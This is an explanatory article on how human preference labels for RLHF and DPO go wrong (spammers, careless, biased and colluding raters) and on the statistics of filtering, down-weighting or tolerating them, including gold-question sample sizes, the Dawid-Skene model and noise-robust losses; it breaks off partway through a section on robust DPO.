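# Filtering bad raters versus tolerating them in human feedback pipelines

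## How human feedback is collected and how raters go wrong

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for training language models on people's judgments of their outputs. A developer starts with a model that has learned to predict text, fine-tunes it on examples of good answers, and then asks people to compare the model's answers. These comparisons become training data for qualities that no program can easily check, such as whether an explanation is clear or a refusal is polite. The usual reason for collecting comparisons, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, is that people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

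Raters, the people who make the comparisons, do not all do the job well. Some click without reading, some have habits that skew their choices, and a few may want to do damage. A developer can try to find these raters and remove them or reduce their influence, or can train in a way that keeps the damage small without finding anyone. Which approach makes sense depends on how the raters go wrong and on what happens to a label after the rater submits it.

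### One label, from prompt to trained model

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses and a label that records which response the rater preferred. MultiPref, a public dataset of human comparisons, includes the prompt "Is a gold or silver necklace better for a gift?" *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the two responses. One was 356 words long and worked through a list of considerations, starting with style. The other was 53 words long and left the choice to personal taste.

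The rater usually sees the responses side by side, has written instructions, and marks a point on a graded scale. Anthropic's early interface had eight steps, from "A is much better" to "B is much better", and no option for a tie. Other interfaces have five steps, with a tie in the middle. Most pipelines then keep only which response won, so the record doesn't show whether the rater was hesitant or certain. The label records which response was better even when both are wrong.

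Some pipelines show each pair to several raters. The number of raters per item is called the overlap. It is four in MultiPref and three to five in HelpSteer2, a similar dataset from NVIDIA. When several raters label the same pair, a developer can take the majority vote or train on every label separately. If only one rater sees a pair, the developer has no other label to check that rater's choice against. Developers often buy this work from vendors, who recruit the raters and deliver labels in weekly batches. Lambert describes a typical contract of about six weeks, in which the buyer expects to throw away more of the early batches than of the later ones.

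The label now has to change a model. In the older route it first trains a reward model, a second model that learns to score responses. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $A$ and $B$ are the two responses, and $r(x,A)$ is the reward, a single number that scores $A$ as an answer to $x$. The left-hand side is the probability that a rater prefers $A$ to $B$. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 for $A$ gives about 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives about 0.95. The probability depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding ten points to both doesn't change it.

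For each prompt $x$, the rater chooses a response $y_w$ and rejects another, $y_l$. Training adjusts the reward model $r$ to minimize the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ across all pairs. Under this loss, the labels that most contradict the model's current scores change it most. If the model already scores the better response 3 points higher, a correct label barely changes it, but a reversed label produces a gradient about twenty times as large. A wrong label on an easy comparison can therefore do more damage than a wrong label on a close one.

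The developer then trains the language model itself to produce responses that earn high rewards, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the separate reward model. Their starting point is that the best possible model under the penalised objective has a known form, which lets one write the reward in terms of the language model's own probabilities. Substituting that expression into the Bradley-Terry formula gives the loss for direct preference optimization, or DPO:

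$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{(x,y_w,y_l)} \log \sigma\big(s(x,y_w) - s(x,y_l)\big), \qquad s(x,y) = \beta \log \dfrac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The loss is an average over all $N$ preference pairs in the dataset. The model being trained is $\pi_\theta$, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that it produces the response $y$ given the prompt $x$. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before this stage. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps $\pi_\theta$ close to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The quantity $s(x,y)$ acts as a reward and is high when $\pi_\theta$ gives a response a higher probability than $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ does. The expression inside $\sigma$ is therefore again a difference between two rewards.

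Each DPO update makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely, with a larger change the more wrongly the model had ranked them. If the rater preferred the long answer about necklaces, the update may also favour long answers elsewhere, since the same parameters produce everything the model writes. One label among many thousands has little effect, but the effect adds up when many labels share the same pattern.

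### The kinds of bad rater

The crudest failure is clicking without reading. *How Much Spam Can You Take?* (Vuurens, de Vries and Eickhoff), a study of people paid to judge search results, distinguishes random spammers, who scatter their answers to hide what they are doing, from uniform spammers, who mostly repeat one answer. In preference work, a uniform spammer might choose the left-hand response two hundred times in a row. Researchers do not agree on what to call spam. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) points out that some definitions assume random answers and others repeated patterns, and that some require intent while others include inattention.

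Carelessness is a milder problem. A careless rater might skim two long answers about tax and miss that one invents a deduction. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) model a rater who, on each pair, either pays attention and reports a real preference or picks an answer at random. Tiredness and lack of expertise both lower the share of pairs that get attention.

A rater who reads everything can still skew the data through a stable bias. The standard example is preferring the longer answer even when the extra paragraphs add nothing. Lambert also lists biases toward certain formatting, flattery, and responses that open well. Because these raters are consistent, asking them the same question twice will not reveal the bias.

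Other raters are inconsistent because they have no settled view to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, draw on decades of survey research to describe answers people give merely because someone asked, and preferences formed on the spot from whatever seems salient. A rater might score a routine greeting from a chatbot highly on Monday and poorly on Thursday, with no reason for either. Lambert notes in *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF that preferences can also drift during labelling.

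Some raters paste both responses into a chatbot, ask which is better and submit its answer. The label may be sensible, but it reflects the chatbot's judgment when the developer paid for a person's. A weaker version of this problem occurs when the labelling tool displays an AI suggestion and the rater goes along with it. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) examines this situation.

Saboteurs give wrong answers on purpose. The simplest kind reverses every label, which is easy to notice. A saboteur who answers correctly on easy items, or on items that look like tests, and wrongly on a chosen subset is harder to catch. Such a rater might judge a thousand pairs honestly and prefer the misleading response only when the prompt concerns one particular company. Raters who only want the money use a similar tactic. Vuurens and colleagues describe "semi-random" spammers, who answer a few questions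 properly in the hope of escaping detection.

Finally, raters can coordinate. Members of a chat group might agree to always choose the response that mentions a certain product. *Mitigating Observation Biases in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation* (2023) models the simplest case, in which colluding raters all give the same label to steer the majority vote. Raters who share a tool or an incentive can also give matching wrong answers without conspiring, and the effect on the data is much the same.

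### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

For most of the methods that follow, a rater's motive matters less than whether their errors are independent of other raters' errors. Errors are independent if, for a given pair with a given right answer, knowing that one rater got it wrong doesn't help you predict whether another did.

Suppose five raters label the same pair, and each is wrong 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority vote is wrong only about 6% of the time. But if all five copy the same reply from a chatbot that is wrong 20% of the time, the majority is also wrong 20% of the time, and the four extra raters add cost but no information.

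Random and systematic rating errors also affect the reward model differently. If 90% of attentive raters would prefer response A, but raters pay attention to only 80% of pairs and choose at random on the rest, A's share of the labels falls to 82%. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap in reward shrinks from about 2.2 to 1.5, but A still gets the higher reward. If instead 60% of attentive raters prefer the shorter response and 30% of the pool always chooses the longer one, the shorter response gets only 42% of the labels. The reward model then learns the wrong order, and collecting more labels from that pool makes this error more certain.

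Raters who click at random are the clearest example of independent error. Raters who always give the same answer do almost as little harm if the interface shuffles the left-right order of the responses separately for each rater, but their errors match if everyone sees the same layout. Careless raters make mostly independent errors, although many tired people will miss the same well-hidden mistake in a response. Errors also tend to cancel when raters' answers vary from day to day, unless the wording of the question or the order of the responses pushes everyone the same way.

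Whether a stable bias averages out depends on how many raters share it. When many raters split the work, one rater's dislike of bullet points is close to independent noise, but a preference for length is not if much of the pool has it. A lone saboteur acts independently of the other raters but chooses where to make errors, so on a rare topic that only a few people label, there may be nothing to cancel them.

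Raters who paste in AI answers are a source of shared errors. In *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) model a careful judgment and a chatbot's answer as related only through the true answer. Two chatbot answers can also match for other reasons, such as similar training data. Developers can't count on raters using different chatbots to restore independence, because different models often give the same wrong answer (*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, 2025). Outright collusion is the extreme case. It breaks the assumption of independence that, according to *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024), many methods for combining labels rely on.

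### Filtering, down-weighting and tolerating

Filtering means removing a rater, or particular labels, before training. Removing a rater discards all of that person's labels, including the good ones, and usually means paying someone else to redo the work. If only a single label is removed, the rest are kept, but the rater can make the same mistake in the next batch.

*Brexit Means Brexit* (2026), a project that labelled Reddit posts by political stance, filtered out raters by comparing each one's answers with the majority among the seven other people who had labelled the same post. If a rater matched that majority less than a quarter of the time, the project discarded their labels in the affected batches and had those posts labelled again. Later it admitted only raters from an approved list. Other pipelines use gold questions, which have known answers, or rater models, which estimate each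 person's error rates along with the true labels.

Down-weighting keeps a rater's labels but gives them less influence. In a weighted vote, two raters with a weight of 0.9 each outvote three with a weight of 0.5. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to DPO. The method estimates how reliable each rater is, measures how strongly the reliable raters agree on each pair, and multiplies that pair's loss by a weight that grows with the agreement. A 5-to-0 vote then moves the model more than a 3-to-2 vote, whereas ordinary DPO treats them alike. The weight never falls below one half, so even an evenly split pair keeps some influence. The method also filters out pairs that it estimates to be ties, but it keeps every rater in the pool.

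Tolerating bad raters means keeping all the labels and using an estimator or loss whose error stays within a known limit when some labels are wrong. The median is a familiar example. If four raters score a response 7, 7, 8 and 7 and a saboteur gives it 0, the mean drops to 5.8 but the median stays at 7, and nobody has to identify the saboteur. However, once saboteurs make up more than half of the raters, they control the median as well.

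Filtering or down-weighting raters requires a record of who gave each label and enough labels from each person to judge their reliability. Tolerating bad raters can work without that record, but it requires an assumption about how many labels are bad or how they go wrong, and that assumption may be false.

### Why disagreement does not show who is wrong

Under the Bradley-Terry model, even careful raters can disagree, so a rater who disagrees with the others isn't necessarily a bad one. Liu and colleagues interpret the model's probability as the share of a population that prefers a response, and each label as a random draw from that population. On this reading, if 70% of people prefer A, two perfectly careful raters will disagree 42% of the time.

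On the necklace question, a rater who wants help choosing may prefer the long answer, while one who finds the question unanswerable may prefer the short one. Other pairs split raters because the request is vague. When told to "Pretend you are a postgresql server", one model introduced itself as a database and another produced a command prompt. Both are fair readings of the request. Ghafouri and colleagues add that "helpful" can mean informative to one rater and emotionally supportive to another. In that case, removing either rater would not help, because the problem is in the instructions.

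Xu and Jurgens (2026) survey research on disagreement among raters in *Beyond Consensus*. They sort the sources of disagreement into the data, the task and the raters, and separate systematic from random variation. Only some of this variation is error. For preference data, it seems best to call a label bad when it does not reflect what the rater would have chosen after reading both responses and following the instructions. This definition covers clicking without reading, skimming, pasting in answers and lying. It is less clear for stable biases, because a preference for long answers is a fault if the instructions say to ignore length, but otherwise may just be a taste.

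*Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth* (2018) describes its removal step as a search for people who constantly disagree with others, and says the step is not meant to penalise departures from the majority. But measuring agreement doesn't show why raters agree or disagree, so a filter based on it can flag an honest minority and pass a group of raters who agree perfectly because they all pasted in the same chatbot's answer.

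Test questions do not reliably separate malicious raters from honest ones. In *Understanding Malicious Behavior in Crowdsourcing Platforms*, Gadiraju, Kawase and colleagues (2015) distinguish "untrustworthy" raters, who fail a simple check, from "malicious" ones, who have ulterior motives. Their categories include honest people who fail a check through inattention and "smart deceivers" who take care to pass it.

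Whether to filter or tolerate bad raters depends on which kinds of bad rater each approach can handle and what drawbacks it has. Filtering throws away some good labels, removes some honest raters, and requires spending money on tests and repeat labelling. Tolerating bad raters leaves some error after training, and keeping that error small takes extra data.

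## Theory of testing and modelling each rater

The most direct way to find a bad rater is to hide gold questions among their ordinary work. The developer then uses the score, say 33 right out of 39, to decide whether the rater is good enough. The score is partly luck, so the number of questions determines how often that decision is wrong.

### How many gold questions a test needs

Suppose good raters get a share $p_1$ of gold questions right and bad raters get a smaller share $p_0$. Over $n$ questions, the score of a rater with accuracy $p$ varies around $p$ with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. The developer picks a cutoff $c$ and fails everyone below it. The scores roughly follow a normal curve, the approximation that NIST's *Sample sizes required* also uses, and 5% of a normal curve lies more than 1.645 standard deviations above its mean. If bad raters are to pass 5% of the time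 and good raters are to fail 5% of the time, the cutoff has to satisfy two conditions at once:

$$p_0 + 1.645\sqrt{\frac{p_0(1-p_0)}{n}} \;=\; c \;=\; p_1 - 1.645\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n}}$$

Solving for $n$ gives a formula equivalent to the one in Zarathu's *Calculate Sample Size Needed to Test 1 Proportion*, an online calculator:

$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\left(\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}+\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\right)}{p_1-p_0}\right)^2$$

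| Good rater's accuracy | Bad rater's accuracy | Gold questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 11 |
| 90% | 70% | 39 |
| 90% | 80% | 133 |
| 75% | 70% | 860 |

The first row is only a rough guide, because the normal approximation is poor for so few questions. The gap between the two accuracies is squared in the formula, so halving it roughly quadruples the number of questions needed. About a dozen gold questions are enough to detect someone who clicks at random, but telling a 75% accurate rater from a 70% accurate one takes 860. That is most of a week's work at the 1,000 labels a week that Liu and colleagues use as an illustration.

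*The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) reports a rule of thumb from earlier research that the number of gold questions should be the square root of the number of labels the rater provides. For 1,000 labels that means about 32, slightly fewer than it takes to distinguish a rater who is 90% accurate from one who is 70% accurate. The paper also warns that raters start to recognise gold questions when a small pool of them is used repeatedly.

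Even with an error rate of 5% each way, many of the people a test removes can be good raters if most of the pool is good. Suppose 10 raters out of 100 are 70% accurate and the other 90 are 90% accurate. The 39-question test would fail nine or ten of the bad raters and four or five of the good ones, so about a third of the people removed would be good raters.

### Testing on pairs without a certain answer

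So far the calculation has assumed that every gold question has a right answer. On many preference pairs, careful people disagree, and this makes testing far more expensive. Liu and colleagues work out how often a rater will agree with an expert. Let $\eta$ be the share of pairs to which the rater pays attention, $p$ the probability that an attentive rater prefers response A, and $p_e$ the same probability for the expert:

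$$P(\text{agree}) = \tfrac{1}{2} + 2\eta\left(p-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)\left(p_e-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

If both probabilities are 70%, a fully attentive rater agrees with the expert 58% of the time, and a rater who pays attention to only 80% of pairs agrees 56.4% of the time. By the formula above, telling those two raters apart would take more than 10,000 questions. If both probabilities are 95%, the agreement rates are 90.5% and 82.4%, and fewer than 200 questions are enough.

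Liu and colleagues also calculate a lower bound on the error of any test, even one that knows the true share of people who prefer each response. On three of four preference datasets, it takes 100 to 500 checked labels per rater to bring this bound down to a reasonable level. The fourth dataset, Skywork, needs far fewer because most of its preferences are clear. They point out that a company able to pay experts to check several hundred labels per rater every week could simply have those experts do the labelling.

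One response is to choose gold questions with clear answers. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, pick the pairs on which an existing reward model is most certain. On most of the six datasets they tested, the reward model agreed with the human label on over 90% of the tenth of pairs where it was most certain. They suggest using a few tens of such questions, up to about a hundred, in the same format as the ordinary work. In an experiment with 90 raters, they compared these with blunt attention checks such as "Please select the first option". Raters who got every realistic gold question right were more accurate on the rest of the work than those who missed one, and this difference was larger than for the attention checks. One weakness is that the method selects the easiest pairs, so a perfect score is weak evidence of how well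 someone handles hard ones.

Raters may also adjust their effort to the test. If a bonus depends on passing, adding questions makes a pass nearly certain for anyone whose accuracy is comfortably above the pass mark, so that person can ease off. Liu, Cai and colleagues prove that, because of this, the uncertainty in the outcome of a test with $n$ questions shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n\log n}$, whereas it would shrink exponentially if effort were fixed.

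The other option is to show the rater some pairs twice, which requires no known answers. In Liu and colleagues' model, the two labels match with probability $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\eta(1-\delta)$, where $\delta/2$ is the chance that an attentive rater changes their answer. With $\delta = 0.1$, a fully attentive rater matches 95% of the time and one who attends to 80% of pairs matches 86% of the time, so about 107 repeated pairs would be enough to tell them apart. In the model, this number does not depend on how close the pairs are. That seems optimistic, since people with no settled view of a close pair may well answer differently the second time even if they read carefully. Repeating pairs also doesn't reveal stable biases, and it reveals raters who always click on the left only if the responses swap sides.

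### The Dawid-Skene model

When several raters label each pair, a developer can estimate their accuracy without test questions. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) describes the standard method, which was developed to estimate how often each observer made mistakes in compiling patient records when nobody knew the patient's true response.

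Their model gives each rater $j$ a confusion matrix, whose entry $C^{(j)}_{tk}$ is the probability that the rater chooses label $k$ when the true label is $t$. A rater who leans toward the left-hand response is likely to choose it whether it is better or worse, which a single accuracy figure would hide. The model also includes $\pi_t$, the share of all items whose true label is $t$.

If we knew the true labels, we could count each rater's errors, and if we knew the error rates, we could work out the most likely true labels. We know neither, so expectation-maximization (EM) starts from a guess at the true labels and alternates between these two steps. Let $\gamma_{it}$ be the current probability that item $i$ has true label $t$. A common starting value is the share of the item's raters who chose $t$.

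The maximization step treats these probabilities as fractional true labels and counts errors against them. Here $y_{ij}$ is the label that rater $j$ gave item $i$, $N$ is the number of items, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise:

$$C^{(j)}_{tk} = \frac{\sum_{i}\gamma_{it}\,\mathbf{1}[y_{ij}=k]}{\sum_{i}\gamma_{it}}, \qquad \pi_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\gamma_{it}$$

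The sums in the first formula cover only the items that rater $j$ labelled. The expectation step then uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each true label:

$$\gamma_{it} = \frac{\pi_t \prod_{j} C^{(j)}_{t,\,y_{ij}}}{\sum_{t'} \pi_{t'} \prod_{j} C^{(j)}_{t',\,y_{ij}}}$$

The product covers the raters who labelled item $i$. The two steps repeat until the estimates converge. Each round leaves the observed labels at least as likely under the model as before, but the process may stop at a local maximum. Huang and colleagues use the same steps, with a third label for ties, to prepare data for DPO.

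Here is one round on a made-up table in which four raters label five preference pairs.

| Pair | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Rater 4 | Probability that A is better, at the start | After one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A | B | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| 2 | B | B | B | A | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| 3 | A | A | A | A | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 4 | B | B | B | B | 0.00 | 0.005 |
| 5 | A | A | B | B | 0.50 | 0.68 |

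The maximization step comes first. The starting probabilities for A add up to 2.5 across the five pairs. Rater 1 chose A on pairs 1, 3 and 5, where those probabilities add up to 2.25, so rater 1's estimated chance of choosing A when A is better is 2.25/2.5 = 0.9. Rater 1's estimated chance of choosing B when B is better is (0.75 + 1)/2.5 = 0.7. Rater 2 gave the same labels, so rater 2's estimates are the same. Rater 3's estimates are 0.7 when A is better and 0.9 when B is better, and rater 4's are 0.5 and 0.7. The estimated share of pairs on which A is better is 2.5/5 = 0.5.

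The vote on pair 5 is tied. If A is better, the chance of seeing the labels A, A, B, B is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.1215. If B is better, it is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.0567. The probability that A is better is therefore 0.1215/(0.1215 + 0.0567), or about 0.68. Majority voting would have to break the tie at random. The model gives A the higher probability because rater 4 disagreed with the majority on pairs 1 and 2, so that rater's label counts for less.

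A second round raises the figure to 0.94, which is far too much confidence to draw from five pairs. The figure depends on raters 1 and 2, who gave the same label every time. They may both be accurate, or they may be copying from the same source, and the table would be the same in either case.

### Removing, weighting and reversing

A fitted Dawid-Skene model amounts to a weighted vote, as Liu and Wang (2019), in *Doubly Robust Crowdsourcing*, show by taking the logarithm of the expectation step. The weights are simplest when there are two labels, both equally likely to be true, and each rater has one accuracy $p$ whichever label is true. A vote from that rater then multiplies the odds in favour of the chosen label by $p/(1-p)$. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each vote counts for

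$$w = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A rater who is 90% accurate gets a weight of 2.20, one who is 60% accurate gets 0.41, and one who guesses gets zero. *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (Shapley and Grofman, 1984) explains that no other rule gets more answers right if raters' errors are independent and their accuracies are known. Its example is a group with two members who are 90% accurate and three who are 60% accurate. The table gives the share of correct decisions for that group and two variations on it.

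| Raters' accuracies | Majority vote | Weak raters removed | Log-odds weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90, 90, 60, 60, 60 | 87.7% | 90.0% | 92.7% |
| 90, 90, 50, 50, 50 | 80.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| 90, 90, 10 | 82.8% | 90.0% | 97.2% |

In the first row, removing the three weaker raters helps because they can no longer outvote the two good ones. But the two good raters disagree on 18% of items, and the developer then has to choose at random. Weighting lets the other three break the tie, and their majority is right 64.8% of the time. Those ties account for the entire difference between 90.0% accuracy with removal and 92.7% with weighting.

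If the three only guess, their votes carry no information, and removing them works as well as weighting them. In the last row, the third rater is wrong nine times out of ten, perhaps from misreading which end of the scale means "better", so the log-odds weight is negative. Romaniega Sancho (2021) points out in *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* that a negative weight is equivalent to reversing that person's vote, which turns a 10% rater into a 90% one. Reversing a reliably wrong rater's votes is therefore more useful than removing them. But reversal requires confidence in the estimate, because reversing a good rater by mistake does more harm than dropping one.

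The weights don't have to be precise. Shapley and Grofman note that in their five-person example, any weights work if the two best raters win when they agree and the other three decide when they don't. Whether a weak rater is useful depends on who else labels the item. When three raters have accuracies of 55%, 60% and 70%, the best rule is to follow the 70% rater and ignore the others. If the 55% rater's accuracy rises to 65%, a simple majority of the three becomes the best rule.

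In practice a developer only has estimates of accuracy, and *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013) shows that no voting rule based on estimates is best for every possible set of raters. Small tests are a particular problem because a rater who gets five out of five gold questions right has an estimated accuracy of 100% and hence an infinite weight, and a rater with 60% accuracy will do this about 8% of the time. The paper also analyses a safer weight, the estimated accuracy minus one half, which is never infinite but can't take full advantage of a single excellent rater.

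These comparisons leave out the main benefit of removing a rater, which is that someone better may do the next batch. If the developer replaces the three 60% raters with 90% raters like the first two, a majority of the five is right 99.1% of the time. No weighting of the original labels comes close to that, but the replacement labels cost money.

### How agreement can reveal accuracy

It may seem odd that anyone can measure accuracy without knowing a single right answer. The reason is that accurate raters agree with each other more often than inaccurate ones do. Suppose again that each rater has one accuracy, and write $e_j = 2p_j - 1$, so that a perfect rater has $e = 1$ and a guesser has $e = 0$. If errors are independent given the truth, raters $j$ and $k$ agree with probability $(1 + e_j e_k)/2$. Doubling the observed agreement rate and subtracting 1 therefore gives an estimate of the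 product, $c_{jk} = e_j e_k$. With three raters there are three products and three unknowns, and the solution for rater 1 is

$$e_1^2 = \frac{c_{12}\,c_{13}}{c_{23}}$$

Suppose raters 1 and 2 are each 90% accurate and rater 3 is 60% accurate. The first two agree on 82% of items, and each agrees with the third on 58%. That gives $e_1^2 = 0.64 \times 0.16/0.16 = 0.64$, so $e_1$ is 0.8 or −0.8, which means rater 1 is 90% or 10% accurate.

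The votes alone cannot show which raters tend to be right, because reversing every true label and swapping each rater's accuracy with their error rate would produce the same votes. One has to assume that raters do better than chance on average. This is usually safe, but it can fail on pairs where most people choose the same appealing wrong answer.

The assumption of independent errors is less safe. Suppose raters 1 and 2 both paste in answers from the same chatbot, which is only 60% accurate, while rater 3 works honestly and is 90% accurate. Raters 1 and 2 agree on everything, and each agrees with rater 3 on 58% of items. The calculation then gives the two copiers an estimated accuracy of 100% and the honest rater 58%. A filter that used these estimates would remove the only good rater. Raters who collude on purpose would benefit in the same way.

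When the developer knows which raters have related errors, Shapley and Grofman suggest grouping those raters into a bloc, finding the best rule for combining votes within it, and giving the bloc a single weighted vote. They also show that when errors are dependent, the best rule may not be a weighted vote at all. In one of their examples, one of three voters is certain to be wrong, but nobody knows which. A unanimous vote must therefore be wrong, so the best rule follows a two-to-one majority but goes against a unanimous one.

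The method also needs raters to label enough of the same items. If only two raters label the same items, their single agreement rate isn't enough to determine two unknown accuracies. A third rater solves that problem, but raters also have to share enough items to estimate their agreement rates precisely. If two raters have 20 pairs in common, their agreement rate has a standard error of about 11 points, which is too large to distinguish 58% from the 50% that guessing would produce.

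### Later models

Dawid-Skene has no term for how hard an item is. Huang and colleagues argue that it still treats raters fairly, since it estimates their reliability jointly with the true preferences. That argument seems only partly right. An ambiguous pair counts for less against the people who labelled it, but if the model gives each option a 50% probability, each rater gets half credit whatever they chose. A careful rater who gets many ambiguous pairs will still look worse than one who gets easy pairs.

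GLAD, a later model, adds a term for item difficulty. In the notation of *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), rater $m$ labels item $i$ correctly with probability $1/(1+e^{-\alpha_m\beta_i})$, where $\alpha_m$ is the rater's ability and $\beta_i$ is how easy the item is. A rater with an ability of 1 is right 90% of the time on an item with $\beta = 2.2$ and 60% of the time on one with $\beta = 0.4$. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) also adds terms for how well an item separates good raters from bad ones and how easy it is to guess. Each extra term must be estimated, and three to five labels per pair leave little data for that.

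MACE adds an explicit spammer state. For each item, a rater either reports the true label or ignores the item and answers from personal habit, such as mostly choosing the left-hand response. The estimated share of items on which a rater spams is then used to measure how trustworthy they are.

Other methods replace EM with procedures that have guarantees. Spectral methods arrange the products $c_{jk}$ in a matrix and estimate the raters' reliabilities from its main eigenvector. Karger, Oh and Shah developed a message-passing method that alternates between estimating the items and estimating the raters. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (Gao and Zhou, 2016) states that this method's error falls exponentially in the number of raters multiplied by the average of $(2p-1)^2$. The value of $(2p-1)^2$ is 0.64 for a 90% rater and 0.04 for a 60%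 rater, so by this measure it takes sixteen 60% raters to match one 90% rater.

Gao and Zhou prove a similar guarantee for a version of EM that stops any estimated accuracy from reaching 0 or 1, where it would get stuck. Typical preference datasets fall far short of the theorem's conditions, so Dawid-Skene is a reasonable procedure for them but has little guarantee. Every rater has to label every item, and with 100,000 items and the 90-and-60 mixture from the example above, the theorem requires at least 56 raters, whereas MultiPref has four labels per pair. The method's starting step also fails if the two labels are equally common among the true answers, which is what happens when an interface shuffles the order of the responses.

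### What a wrong model costs

Gao and Zhou construct one case in which Dawid-Skene beats majority vote and another in which it loses. In the first, a few experts are always right and everyone else guesses. Majority vote works only if the number of experts grows faster than the square root of the number of raters. With 100 raters, the guessers outvote the experts on about 15% of items if there are 10 experts and about 38% if there are 3. Given enough items, Dawid-Skene can pick out the experts because they always agree with one another, and its error falls exponentially as the number of experts grows.

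In the second case, which Gao and Zhou credit to Nihar Shah, there are two types of item and two equal groups of raters. Each group is 80% accurate on its own type and guesses on the other. One type is rare, making up only about $\sqrt{m}$ of the $m$ items. This version of Dawid-Skene gives each rater a single accuracy, so the specialists in the rare type look like guessers and get almost no weight. The labels for the rare items then depend almost entirely on the other group, which is guessing.

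Suppose there are 100 raters and 10,000 items, 100 of them rare. A majority vote gets about one item in 2,000 wrong, whichever type it is. Dawid-Skene gets almost every common item right and about half of the rare ones wrong. Its overall accuracy is still around 99.5%, so a developer looking only at that number would miss the problem. In a preference dataset, the rare items might be the medical questions, and the raters given almost no weight might be the nurses. Filtering by estimated accuracy would remove the nurses altogether. Gao and Zhou suggest adding an unobserved area of expertise for each rater, but they leave open whether the resulting method would have any guarantee.

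In both cases, each item has a correct answer, but people can reasonably disagree about whether a chatbot conversation is safe. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) applies Dawid-Skene to such safety ratings. The fitted model estimated that raters recognised unsafe conversations 78% to 83% of the time but safe ones only 50% to 61% of the time, which is close to guessing. It treated legitimate disagreement as incompetence, which shifted its estimates of the true labels toward "unsafe".

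## Theory of learning without identifying the bad raters

How well a developer can tolerate bad raters without identifying them depends on how the labels go wrong. If the mistakes are random, the developer mainly needs more data. If an attacker chooses the mistakes, more data can't remove all of the error, but the remaining error is much smaller when the bad labels all come from a limited group of raters. If most raters are bad, the developer also needs a few labels from someone trustworthy.

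### Random flips

The mildest assumption is that every label has the same flip rate $\varepsilon$, the probability that it comes out reversed. If a share $p$ of careful raters prefer response A, the share of recorded labels in favour of A is

$$\tilde p = p(1-\varepsilon) + (1-p)\varepsilon = p(1-2\varepsilon)+\varepsilon$$

At a flip rate of 0.2, an 80% preference shows up as 68%. Inattentive raters are a special case. Someone who picks at random on a fifth of the pairs has a flip rate of only 0.1, because half of the random picks are right. Flips shrink the gaps in reward but preserve the order of the responses, as long as the flip rate is below one half.

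The gaps shrink most on clear comparisons. At a flip rate of 0.2, a response that 99% of people prefer appears to be preferred by only 79%, which cuts the gap from 4.6 to 1.35.

### Correcting the loss for flips

A developer who knows the flip rate can build it into the loss. Let $z = s(x,y_w)-s(x,y_l)$ be the model's lead for the response that the rater chose, and let $\ell(z) = -\log\sigma(z)$ be the ordinary DPO loss on that pair. Allowing for flips, the probability of the recorded label is $(1-\varepsilon)\sigma(z)+\varepsilon\sigma(-z)$, and one could train on the negative logarithm of this expression. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, show how this leads to a simpler loss that practitioners were already using. The logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality), so the exact loss is never more than

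$$\ell_{\text{smooth}}(z) = (1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(z) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-z)$$

This is label smoothing, also known as conservative DPO. At a flip rate of 0.2, each label counts as 80% of a vote for the chosen response and 20% for the rejected one. The loss on a single label is lowest when the model gives the chosen response a probability of 0.8, which is a lead of 1.39. Training reduces any larger lead, so one label can't make the model extremely confident.

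Label smoothing limits the model's confidence, but it doesn't undo the flips. If flips have reduced an 80% preference for A to 68% in the recorded labels, smoothing reduces it further. The loss is then lowest when the model gives A a probability of 0.68 × 0.8 + 0.32 × 0.2, or about 0.61.

Robust DPO, the method that Ray Chowdhury and colleagues propose, uses a loss that equals the clean loss on average over the flips:

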